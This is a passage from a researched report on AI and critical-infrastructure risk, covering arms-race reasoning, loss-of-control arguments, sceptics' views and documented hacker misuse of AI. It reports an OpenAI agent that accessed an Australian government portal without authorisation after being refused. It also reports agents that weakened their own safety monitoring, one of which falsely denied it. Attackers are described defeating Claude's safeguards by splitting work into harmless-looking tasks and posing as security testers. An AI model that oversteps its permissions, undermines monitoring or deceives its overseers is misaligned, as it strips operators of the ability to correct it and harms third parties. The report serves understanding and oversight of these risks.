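| Only the rival races | 0 | −0.8 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |

In the second column, racing is better whatever the rival does (4 against 3, and 2 against 0). With the risk included, racing is still better if the rival races (0 against −0.8), but holding back is better if the rival holds back (3 against 2.8). A country's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and argue that a country's own choice can influence its rival's.

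The added risk comes partly from haste. Rendall and colleagues argue that unsafe AGI is quicker and easier to build than safe AGI, so a race leaves less time and money for alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder. Its supporters reply, fairly, that alignment researchers learn most from the most capable models and increasingly use them as assistants, so slower development would slow safety work too. Even so, a country six months ahead can pause for at most six months before its rival catches up. If Meserole's figures are right, the time that Aschenbrenner hoped to use for safety work has shrunk by more than half.

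China may not be racing at all. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI widely in manufacturing, health care and government, and that AGI is not their goal. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own limits on selling advanced chips to China. But Chinese companies may have different goals from their government. DeepSeek has named AGI as its aim since its founding in 2023, so American officials could reasonably worry about a race even if the Chinese government never formally chose to enter one.

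## The view that AI systems themselves are the danger

The arguments about hackers and China assume that AI does what somebody wants it to do. Some officials and researchers worry more about AI that doesn't, which could do harm even without an enemy. They make two arguments, which need different evidence. The first is that power, water and telecoms will come to depend on AI systems that sometimes fail, if only because of ordinary software faults, and that few people will be left who could take over when they do. The second is that AI systems may pursue a task in ways their operators never intended and cannot reliably stop.

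### Dependence

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a detailed version of the first argument on 3 December 2026. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe how AI and critical infrastructure depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. But AI runs in data centres that need power and water, and it needs telecoms to carry its information.

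A power failure can disable AI that helps run the grid, which makes the failure harder to repair. Suppose a grid operator balances supply and demand with AI that runs in a distant data centre. If a storm cuts the data centre's power and its backup generators run out of fuel, the operator loses the AI while trying to restore electricity, including to the data centre itself.

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace workers, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. For example, a water company with 40 pumping stations and 20 operators, each able to run two stations by hand, could keep every station going if its AI failed. If it had cut its staff to five, it could run only ten stations, and those five may be out of practice because they normally just watch a screen. The cuts would save the company money every month, but the harm would appear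 only when the AI failed, when it would be too late to hire and train replacements.

Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think the stakes are higher with AI. When an AI model fails at a bank, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but when an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, customers may lose power or water.

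Many operators may also rely on the same few suppliers. The same three researchers warned in January 2024 about how much depends on a handful of cloud companies, and they say several large outages have since demonstrated the risk. If ten utilities each use different software that fails on one day in 1,000, they will average between three and four failures a year among them, almost always one at a time, so neighbours can help. If all ten use the same model from the same data centre, the average stays the same, but all ten fail together about once every three years.

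Pendleton and colleagues propose applying to AI the established standards and practices that have made earlier technologies safe enough for critical systems. Their recommendation is for federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies, and they emphasise timing most. Operators can build in resilience now, while huge sums are going into AI, but changing course later may be prohibitively expensive. For the imaginary water company, this would presumably mean keeping enough manual controls and trained people to run the most important pumps, and practising without the AI.

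This argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't rely on guesses about future AI. It is much less clear how far the dependence has gone, and the incomplete sector assessments that GAO criticised don't show this. AI may also prevent more failures than it causes, and Pendleton and colleagues themselves credit it with spotting weaknesses in operational technology faster. A utility could have fewer outages overall and still be worse prepared for the rare big one. The argument therefore supports keeping backups, but gives little reason to keep AI out of infrastructure altogether.

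### Why operators might lose control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the argument about losing control of AI doesn't require a system to hate people or be conscious. A system that plans how to reach an objective may select whatever actions improve its chances. More resources, continued operation and fewer restrictions help with many objectives, so a system might act to get them even though nobody asked it to. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist being stopped.

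Whether such behaviour becomes dangerous depends partly on how well people can detect and interrupt it. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and stop them. In the invented example below, capability doubles every year while control grows by half.

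| Year | Capability | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| 3 | 80 | 67.5 | +12.5 |

Anyone who checked after a year would find the margin unchanged, but two years later it would be gone. This is roughly why people who hold this view want to act before a disaster happens. But there is no common unit for the two quantities, so nobody can say which row describes the world. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the formula as shorthand and note that a gap can widen while safeguards remain adequate.

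AI is doing more of the work of AI research, which could make capabilities grow even faster. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Developers' ability to control AI might also improve faster if the same systems are good at safety research, but developers would have to trust systems whose reliability they were still trying to establish.

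Human extinction is a much larger claim than loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that, to cause extinction, a harmful process has to have serious effects in the world, spread widely, continue despite attempts to stop it, cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe and leave no way to recover. Each step needs its own evidence, and people live in so many places and circumstances that even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone.

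They also describe a slower route, in which people hand over more and more important decisions until they cannot realistically take them back. The argument about dependence overlaps here with the one about control, because a society that could no longer run its grid or waterworks without AI would find it hard to switch the AI off.

### From Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

Governments first acknowledged the problem together in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. The declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but does not use the word "existential". It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the causes.

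Other officials did use the word "existential" at the time. Shortly before the summit, Britain's Government Office for Science wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an "existential threat" from future frontier AI, although many experts thought one very unlikely. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, spoke in London that week of what people call the "existential threats of AI", then applied the term to harms that were already happening, such as an old man losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

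For a while official language moved away from loss of control. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and hostile states. The institute's directors raised loss of control again on 29 November 2026, in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026), a member of the committee, published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

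De Zoete and Burnikell warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said they were "highly uncertain" about this, and about whether AI could come to improve itself with no human involvement. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

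Burnham sounded surer than the letter. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that as AI advances towards systems that could build themselves, "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

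- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham called these the start of a conversation, and they are still some way from becoming rules. The first is a goal that nobody yet knows how to guarantee for the strongest systems. The third could be tested sooner, but that depends on what companies let outsiders see. Byrne complained in the same session that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

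Part of Burnham's evidence was a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The attack's speed and nature suggested to him that AI tools had enabled it. If they did, the attack is a reason to fear people who attack with AI, but it is little evidence about whether AI will escape its operators.

Downing Street's statement doesn't use the word "existential", and Burnham told the MPs that he did not wish "to alarm anybody, or to create a sense that all is doom". The passages he read out from the letter referred to "potentially significant consequences for harm", which could mean almost anything from a string of data breaches to extinction. Perhaps officials avoid "existential" because people would then ask them for a probability they can't give, whereas "control" suggests steps a government can ask companies to take.

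### The Medicare breach

By the time Burnham spoke, officials had a real case to discuss. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), researchers at OpenAI had an internal agent look into public spending on medicines. After several Australian websites refused its requests for data, the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

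The harm was small. Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York on 24 September that the agent had read public and non-public files and written files to an internal server (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The portal held general statistics, and investigators found no sign that the agent had seen anyone's personal details. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

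The delay angered the government more than the loss did. A timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawn from documents tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public tip-offs. Staff there noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived. No Australian agency had detected the intrusion before OpenAI reported it.

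Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". He set up a taskforce and drew the general lesson that "humans must remain in control", which Burnham repeated two months later. His opening remarks mentioned "significant risks" and, like the British statement, did not include the word "existential".

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the resulting recommendations. It called the system "a rogue AI agent" in a release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It is considering compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time and a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the government also plans a dedicated regulator. These measures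 place responsibility on the company, however independently the agent behaved.

OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation", and that it had not intended this. It called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and apologised for it and for how the company had handled it. OpenAI had already announced a framework for investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without permission or evade oversight.

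By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Later that month it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

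### Are the incidents too minor to matter?

A sceptic can fairly say that the Medicare breach was trivial. The information was innocuous enough to publish afterwards, and the website was poorly protected (Marles said it was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence"). The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and companies run tests partly to find bad behaviour before customers do. On this account, OpenAI made an ordinary management mistake by giving an unfinished system access to the open internet.

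The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) answered this in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the full report of the taskforce's inquiry. It accepted that the immediate damage was slight, but said the incident mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. The government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks, but not for an incident like this. PM&C expects more such incidents, and cites comparable ones outside Australia that OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed. Marles said the agent "wasn't asked to" act as it did.

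The reply is convincing about oversight. The incident may have been a test for OpenAI, but the server belonged to a real government that had not agreed to take part. The company took weeks to find out what its own agent had done, which suggests that operators can't be counted on to step in quickly. The harm was limited by what happened to be on the portal. An agent that behaved the same way with access to a plant's controllers could do far more damage.

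The breach is much weaker evidence for catastrophe. The Medicare agent clearly acted against its operators' intentions, but it is unknown whether they could have stopped it, because nobody noticed what it was doing and tried. OpenAI found no evidence that it had deleted data or set up continuing access. The monitoring cases come closer to a real loss of control, since an agent that weakens its own monitoring is harder to correct, but OpenAI was still able to find and report them.

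## The view that the warnings are overstated

The doubts about the Medicare breach are part of a wider argument that official warnings about AI go well beyond the evidence. The people who make this argument mostly accept that hackers use AI and that models have become good at finding software flaws, but they don't think this will lead to the catastrophes officials describe. In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Jiwon Lim calls such fears "understandable, but misplaced", because AI has so far mostly made old methods faster and cheaper. In 2025 RUSI's *AI and Cyber* warned that exaggerated fear could lead to misguided policy.

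### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broadest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI normal because they think people and institutions can stay in control of it and its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

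"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's use of those products. It argues that inventions can come suddenly but use spreads slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, the software company Epic made a tool for hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help predict sepsis before anyone suspects it.

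Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution wherever errors have serious consequences. If they are right, a utility won't let AI control its pumps just because a new model scores well on tests. The dependence that Pendleton and colleagues fear would then grow slowly enough for people to notice.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords. An attacker combines many such harmless-looking tasks, and only the attacker sees the whole plan. A model strict enough to refuse them all would turn away honest users, while a laxer one would still help attackers who split up their work. Spam filters and browser warnings work whether a person or an AI wrote the email,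 and so do limits on what a stolen password can open. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences would help against an AI system that acted against its operators' intentions.

They left military AI out of their analysis, so it can't be used to judge the risks to nuclear command. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledge that slow adoption does not protect against people who want to cause harm, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be "at real risk". Their view of cyberattacks is therefore closer to that of the cyber agencies than to that of anyone who calls the danger hype. They disagree with many officials mainly about the remedy, since they would rather strengthen defences everywhere than restrict models.

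### Most intruders use old weaknesses

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that fast, automated attacks are decades old. In 2003 the number of machines infected by a program called SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, without any AI. Ransomware gangs still do some of their work by hand, chiefly moving from the first computer to the rest of the network. Hutchins thinks an ordinary script could do most of that, and that gangs haven't bothered to write one because their attacks succeed without it. The security company CrowdStrike found that intruders needed 29 minutes on average to make that first move in 2025, but the time had been falling since before ChatGPT appeared.

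Other figures also point to ordinary neglect. Lim notes that 82 per cent of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that many intruders log in with stolen passwords. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. In the year to October 2025, software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in, for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon blames slow patching, and the data predate the recent surge in AI flaw-finding. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that CISA lists as already exploited by attackers, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43.

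The cyber agencies could accept all of these figures, since they expect AI to exploit old weaknesses. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), attackers are using AI to cut the time needed to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. A count of "known" flaws can also hide the part AI played, because once a software maker announces a flaw, any later attack on it counts as exploiting a known weakness, even if an AI model found the flaw.

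So the sceptics are right about what operators should fix, but this doesn't show that AI leaves the danger unchanged.

### Breaking in is a long way from causing a disaster

People have predicted catastrophic cyberattacks since the early days of the web. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026), who teaches cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, argues that these attacks have not happened because they are hard to organise and carry out. AI lets attackers do more with less, but he finds little evidence that it makes an operation more likely to achieve its aim.

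His explanation is that attackers rely on deception to enter and manipulate a system unnoticed, while defenders have to detect unusual activity in a mass of data. AI models are much better at detection than at deception. Large organisations also have more data for a model to search, so Maschmeyer expects the defender's advantage to be greater when the stakes are higher. In his view, criminals with AI will do more damage to poorly protected victims, but a state that uses it against a well-defended power company will gain little and may do worse, because models make mistakes that give an intruder away.

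A British test gives this some support. The AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Hutchins estimates the cost at roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per successful attack, enough for a gang to hire several human hackers. The network was also deliberately easy to break into, and nobody was defending it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, compared the model to a striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper, according to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*.

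But some real organisations have nobody defending their networks either. The institute judged that the model could attack "small, weakly defended" business systems by itself once it had access, and the office networks of many small water companies could fit that description. The model's success rate was still rising as the testers allowed it more computation, and Martin also said AI's hacking abilities were improving faster than people had thought.

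Maschmeyer's theory has conditions too, including that defenders patch the flaws they find. Verizon's figures suggest they increasingly don't. He also believes language models have built-in limits on original and deceptive work. He published this the day after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. That result counts against a limit on originality, at least in finding flaws. The British test provides little evidence about deception, because there was nobody to deceive.

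None of this evidence covers attacks on physical equipment. The simulated network was a corporate one, and the institute's result does not measure how well a model could handle a plant's controllers. The sceptics' distinction between an intrusion and a disaster therefore still holds, though it is safer to rely on for well-defended organisations than for weakly defended ones.

### Who gains from alarm

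Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and some have exaggerated the threat. In 2025 MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security claimed that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks used AI. Several prominent researchers dismissed the claim, and the report was temporarily withdrawn, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*. The "first AI-powered ransomware", which filled the technology news for weeks, turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack. Hutchins says that researchers he asks about their own companies' alarming reports often disagree with how the marketing department presented their work. The alarm does seem to increase security budgets. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) describes security chiefs at large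 companies as "flush with expanded budgets" to fend off AI attacks.

AI companies have a different incentive, because a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model to automate most of an espionage campaign, and some researchers responded with this charge, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

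The charge of exaggeration is less direct against governments. Kapoor and Narayanan think drastic action appeals to officials because it puts the burden on the companies that create the risk, and because a president can take it alone. Better defences need legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. This explains why officials might prefer drastic remedies, but it is not evidence that they inflate the threat. However, an agency risks more blame for missing a disaster than for warning of one that never happens.

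Some officials have clearly shown restraint as well. *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that in April 2026, two weeks after the Mythos announcement, Richard Horne of the NCSC said he did not consider AI a national security threat at present. He said new models were "not finding new attacks" but exposing more vulnerabilities. An agency trying to raise alarm would be unlikely to say this so soon after the announcement. Companies can also have reason to play down a danger, and OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

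One well-placed sceptic, Daniel Stenberg, checked whether the claims were exaggerated. He leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In May 2026 he received the results of a Mythos scan of curl's code. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, which was of low severity. Stenberg concluded in *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

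Some later events cast doubt on that verdict. The next release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*). In September an Anthropic employee using the company's new scanner found a flaw that Stenberg called one of curl's worst in a long time, although he thought a successful attack using it was unlikely. But when the same scanner reported 45 more vulnerabilities in November, his team confirmed only five, all minor (daniel.haxx.se, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

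Before Mythos, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, so the easier flaws were gone. Stenberg complained that Mythos seemed little better than its rivals, not that AI was bad at finding flaws. If he was right, Anthropic oversold the model, but keeping only that model off the market also protected people less than it appeared to.

### How likely is the harm?

The sceptics' best-documented complaint is that official assessments describe what could go wrong without estimating how likely it is. Executive Order 14110 required the lead agencies for American infrastructure to evaluate the risks of AI in their sectors and find ways to reduce them. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) checks the resulting assessments, which covered 16 sectors and one subsector, against six requirements drawn from federal guidance.

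| What an assessment should contain | Complete in | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| The method used | 15 of 17 | 2 partial |
| Uses of AI in the sector | 17 of 17 | None |
| Potential risks, including threats, weaknesses, likelihood and impact | 0 of 17 | 16 partial, 1 missing |
| Level of risk, combining likelihood with size of harm | 0 of 17 | None measured both |
| Ways to reduce the risks | 16 of 17 | 1 missing |
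| Which remedy addresses which risk | 0 of 17 | 7 partial, 10 missing |

Only one assessment gave the likelihood of any threat. An operator with a limited budget needs likelihoods to rank threats. Suppose one threat has a 1 in 5 chance each year of causing $20 million in damage, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion. The expected loss is $4 million a year from the first and $1 million from the second, but a ranking based only on potential damage would put the second first.

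The agencies told GAO that they had little data, that 90 days was too short and that uses of AI were changing quickly. DHS also hadn't asked for likelihood in its template. GAO recommended that DHS quickly correct its guidance and template and share them with every lead agency. DHS agreed and promised to do so by 31 March 2025. It had already closed some of the gaps with a revised template in August 2024, but in February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with a deadline two years later than DHS had first promised.

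Officials can fairly answer that nobody knows the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, arguing that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but there is no record or exact model for AI catastrophes. They regard the published estimates as personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. It is therefore awkward for sceptics to demand a precise figure, but they can still ask for a rough ranking with the uncertainty stated, which the 17 assessments did not provide.

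British assessments are clearer about likelihood, because the NCSC attaches defined probability terms to its forecasts, but they are vaguer about how severe an attack would be. Even a minor attack would fulfil the ransomware forecast for 2028. The lack of an estimate is not evidence that a risk is small, however.

### Which predictions have held

Some sceptical judgements from before 2026 have already proved wrong. Critics of Anthropic's November 2025 report argued that AI still needed people because it could only copy, according to TechRadar. Five months later Mythos Preview was finding flaws that nobody had known about. Hutchins replies that models look for variations on coding mistakes documented over some 50 years, which may be true, but a variation that nobody knew about is still a zero-day.

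Narayanan and Kapoor were too confident that people would promptly catch a misbehaving system. They imagined a robot that was sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and tried to steal them, and they predicted "immediate shutdown and redesign". But in the Medicare case, OpenAI took weeks to find out what its agent had done. Their broader point still holds, since nobody had put that agent in charge of anything important. It is not yet clear whether adoption in safety-critical work will be slow, as they forecast. The sector assessments of early 2024 found AI mostly in tasks that were already partly automated, but they came too early to test the forecast.

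The most cautious prediction has held up best. In 2025, Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* quoted experts who said that several factors limited the risk of catastrophic harm from AI-aided cyberattacks "for now". In April 2026 Maschmeyer knew of no state attack in which AI had achieved something previously impossible, and in September Hutchins still called AI-automated attacks "extremely rare". This is good evidence against predictions of imminent disaster, but much weaker evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 20 each year, any given year would still have a 95 per cent chance of passing without one.

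## What hostile states and criminals have done with AI

Much of what the public knows about hackers' use of AI comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft look for signs of crime or espionage among their customers, close the accounts involved and publish some of the cases. Since October 2026, government agencies and the firms that investigate break-ins have published many more cases, which they describe from the victims' side.

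An AI company can read what an attacker asked its model to do, so there is little doubt that AI was involved, but the company may know little about who the attacker was or what happened to the victims. Someone investigating a break-in can see the damage, but usually has to infer from the speed and pattern of the traffic that the attacker used AI. It therefore makes sense to rate the evidence in each case separately for who did it and for whether they used AI.

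### Anthropic's two cases from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped to break in, and collected passwords and files. It then read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and were occasionally higher.

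The criminal supplied the goals, a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude made many of the other decisions, including which data to take. Anthropic did not name the criminal or report how many victims paid. The case is probably the extortion campaign that the American director of national intelligence cited to the Senate in March 2026.

A month later Anthropic detected a more organised operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

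The attackers had built software that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of what to take.

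Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The estimate measures the amount of work, which can differ a lot from its importance. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, around 95 per cent of the total time, while a person spent two to ten minutes deciding whether to attack.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

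Anthropic gave no technical evidence linking the group to the Chinese state, so outsiders have to take that attribution on trust. The group's use of AI is much better established, because Anthropic could observe it directly.

The August report also describes a case closer to infrastructure, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker used Claude for nine months as an adviser, programmer and analyst in a campaign against Vietnam. Anthropic thought the hacker had probably compromised major telecoms providers and government databases. It found the language, methods and targets "consistent with" Chinese state operations, which is weaker than saying the state was responsible.

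### More ordinary use by Russia, Iran and North Korea

Most of the state use of AI that companies had reported before then was far more mundane. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups. A Russian military intelligence group had used the models to research satellite communications and radar. An Iranian group had asked for help with code and phishing messages, and a North Korean group had looked for defence experts to target. OpenAI judged that its models gave such users only limited, incremental help.

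That October OpenAI described an Iranian group called CyberAv3ngers, which had attacked industrial controllers at American water utilities in 2023. Its members had asked ChatGPT about such controllers, but OpenAI concluded that they had learned nothing they couldn't have found without AI. In January 2025 Google similarly reported that state hackers using its Gemini model had become more productive but had not gained new capabilities. Iranian groups used Gemini the most, and Russian groups used it rather little.

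Later in 2025, Ukrainian investigators found malware that queried an open-weight language model for commands to run during an attack. They attributed it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hackers known as APT28. Google said it was the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation.

North Korea's most successful use of AI has been in employment fraud, which has involved little hacking. Its government places workers in remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names and takes their wages. Anthropic found that some of these workers relied on Claude to pass interviews, write code and even understand a casual remark about a picnic. About 80 per cent of their use looked like the work of people who already had jobs. The FBI estimates that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but it began before these tools existed, so AI can't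 account for all of that.

### From assistants to teams of agents

By 2026 some attackers were directing teams of AI agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors in its cyber cases range from suspected state spies to a single activist, and the report describes none of them as a terrorist group.

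The most serious state case involves a Russian group. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments have identified as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole email from at least eight. It also took designs for a drone's vision system from one manufacturer and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

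The Russian group used AI at every stage, most unusually to keep its tools from being detected. Attackers normally have to stop and write new malware once security products recognise what they have. The group's AI agents checked whether products had started to detect its tools, then changed and rebuilt the tools until the products no longer detected them. People mostly refined the instructions and decided whom to attack. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders develop them.

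Criminals made similar gains in speed. Anthropic linked several groups of thieves to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also used AI agents, which did nearly all the work, to collect more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Other affiliates reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, the intruders claimed they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic did not report that they had done so.

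Anthropic also found a group of Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha, who used AI to look for software flaws around the clock. Two of them were undergraduates. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. The group targeted about 50 organisations and collected material that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic did not call it a state operation. According to Anthropic, the group's hands-on intrusions were all in China, yet it also obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, so the extent of its activity abroad is unclear.

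The case that best supports fears about weaker attackers involves one French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14 of them, partly through an undocumented flaw in website software. The activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from one campaign platform, then built a search engine that let anyone look up members of the targeted movement by name. For a month, the activist used only stolen access to AI models, which other customers paid for.

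Some criminals have started to attack the AI industry. A Russian-speaking group targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

The clearest case of AI use from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel is propaganda. Anthropic closed three accounts belonging to Iranian state-aligned institutions, one of which had used Claude during the war to write false claims and attribute them to American think tanks. Channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards spread material from the wider operation. American officials also suspect Iran of a series of cyberattacks on freezers at military bases, Nextgov reported in October, but that suspicion does not show that the attackers used AI.

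### Artex

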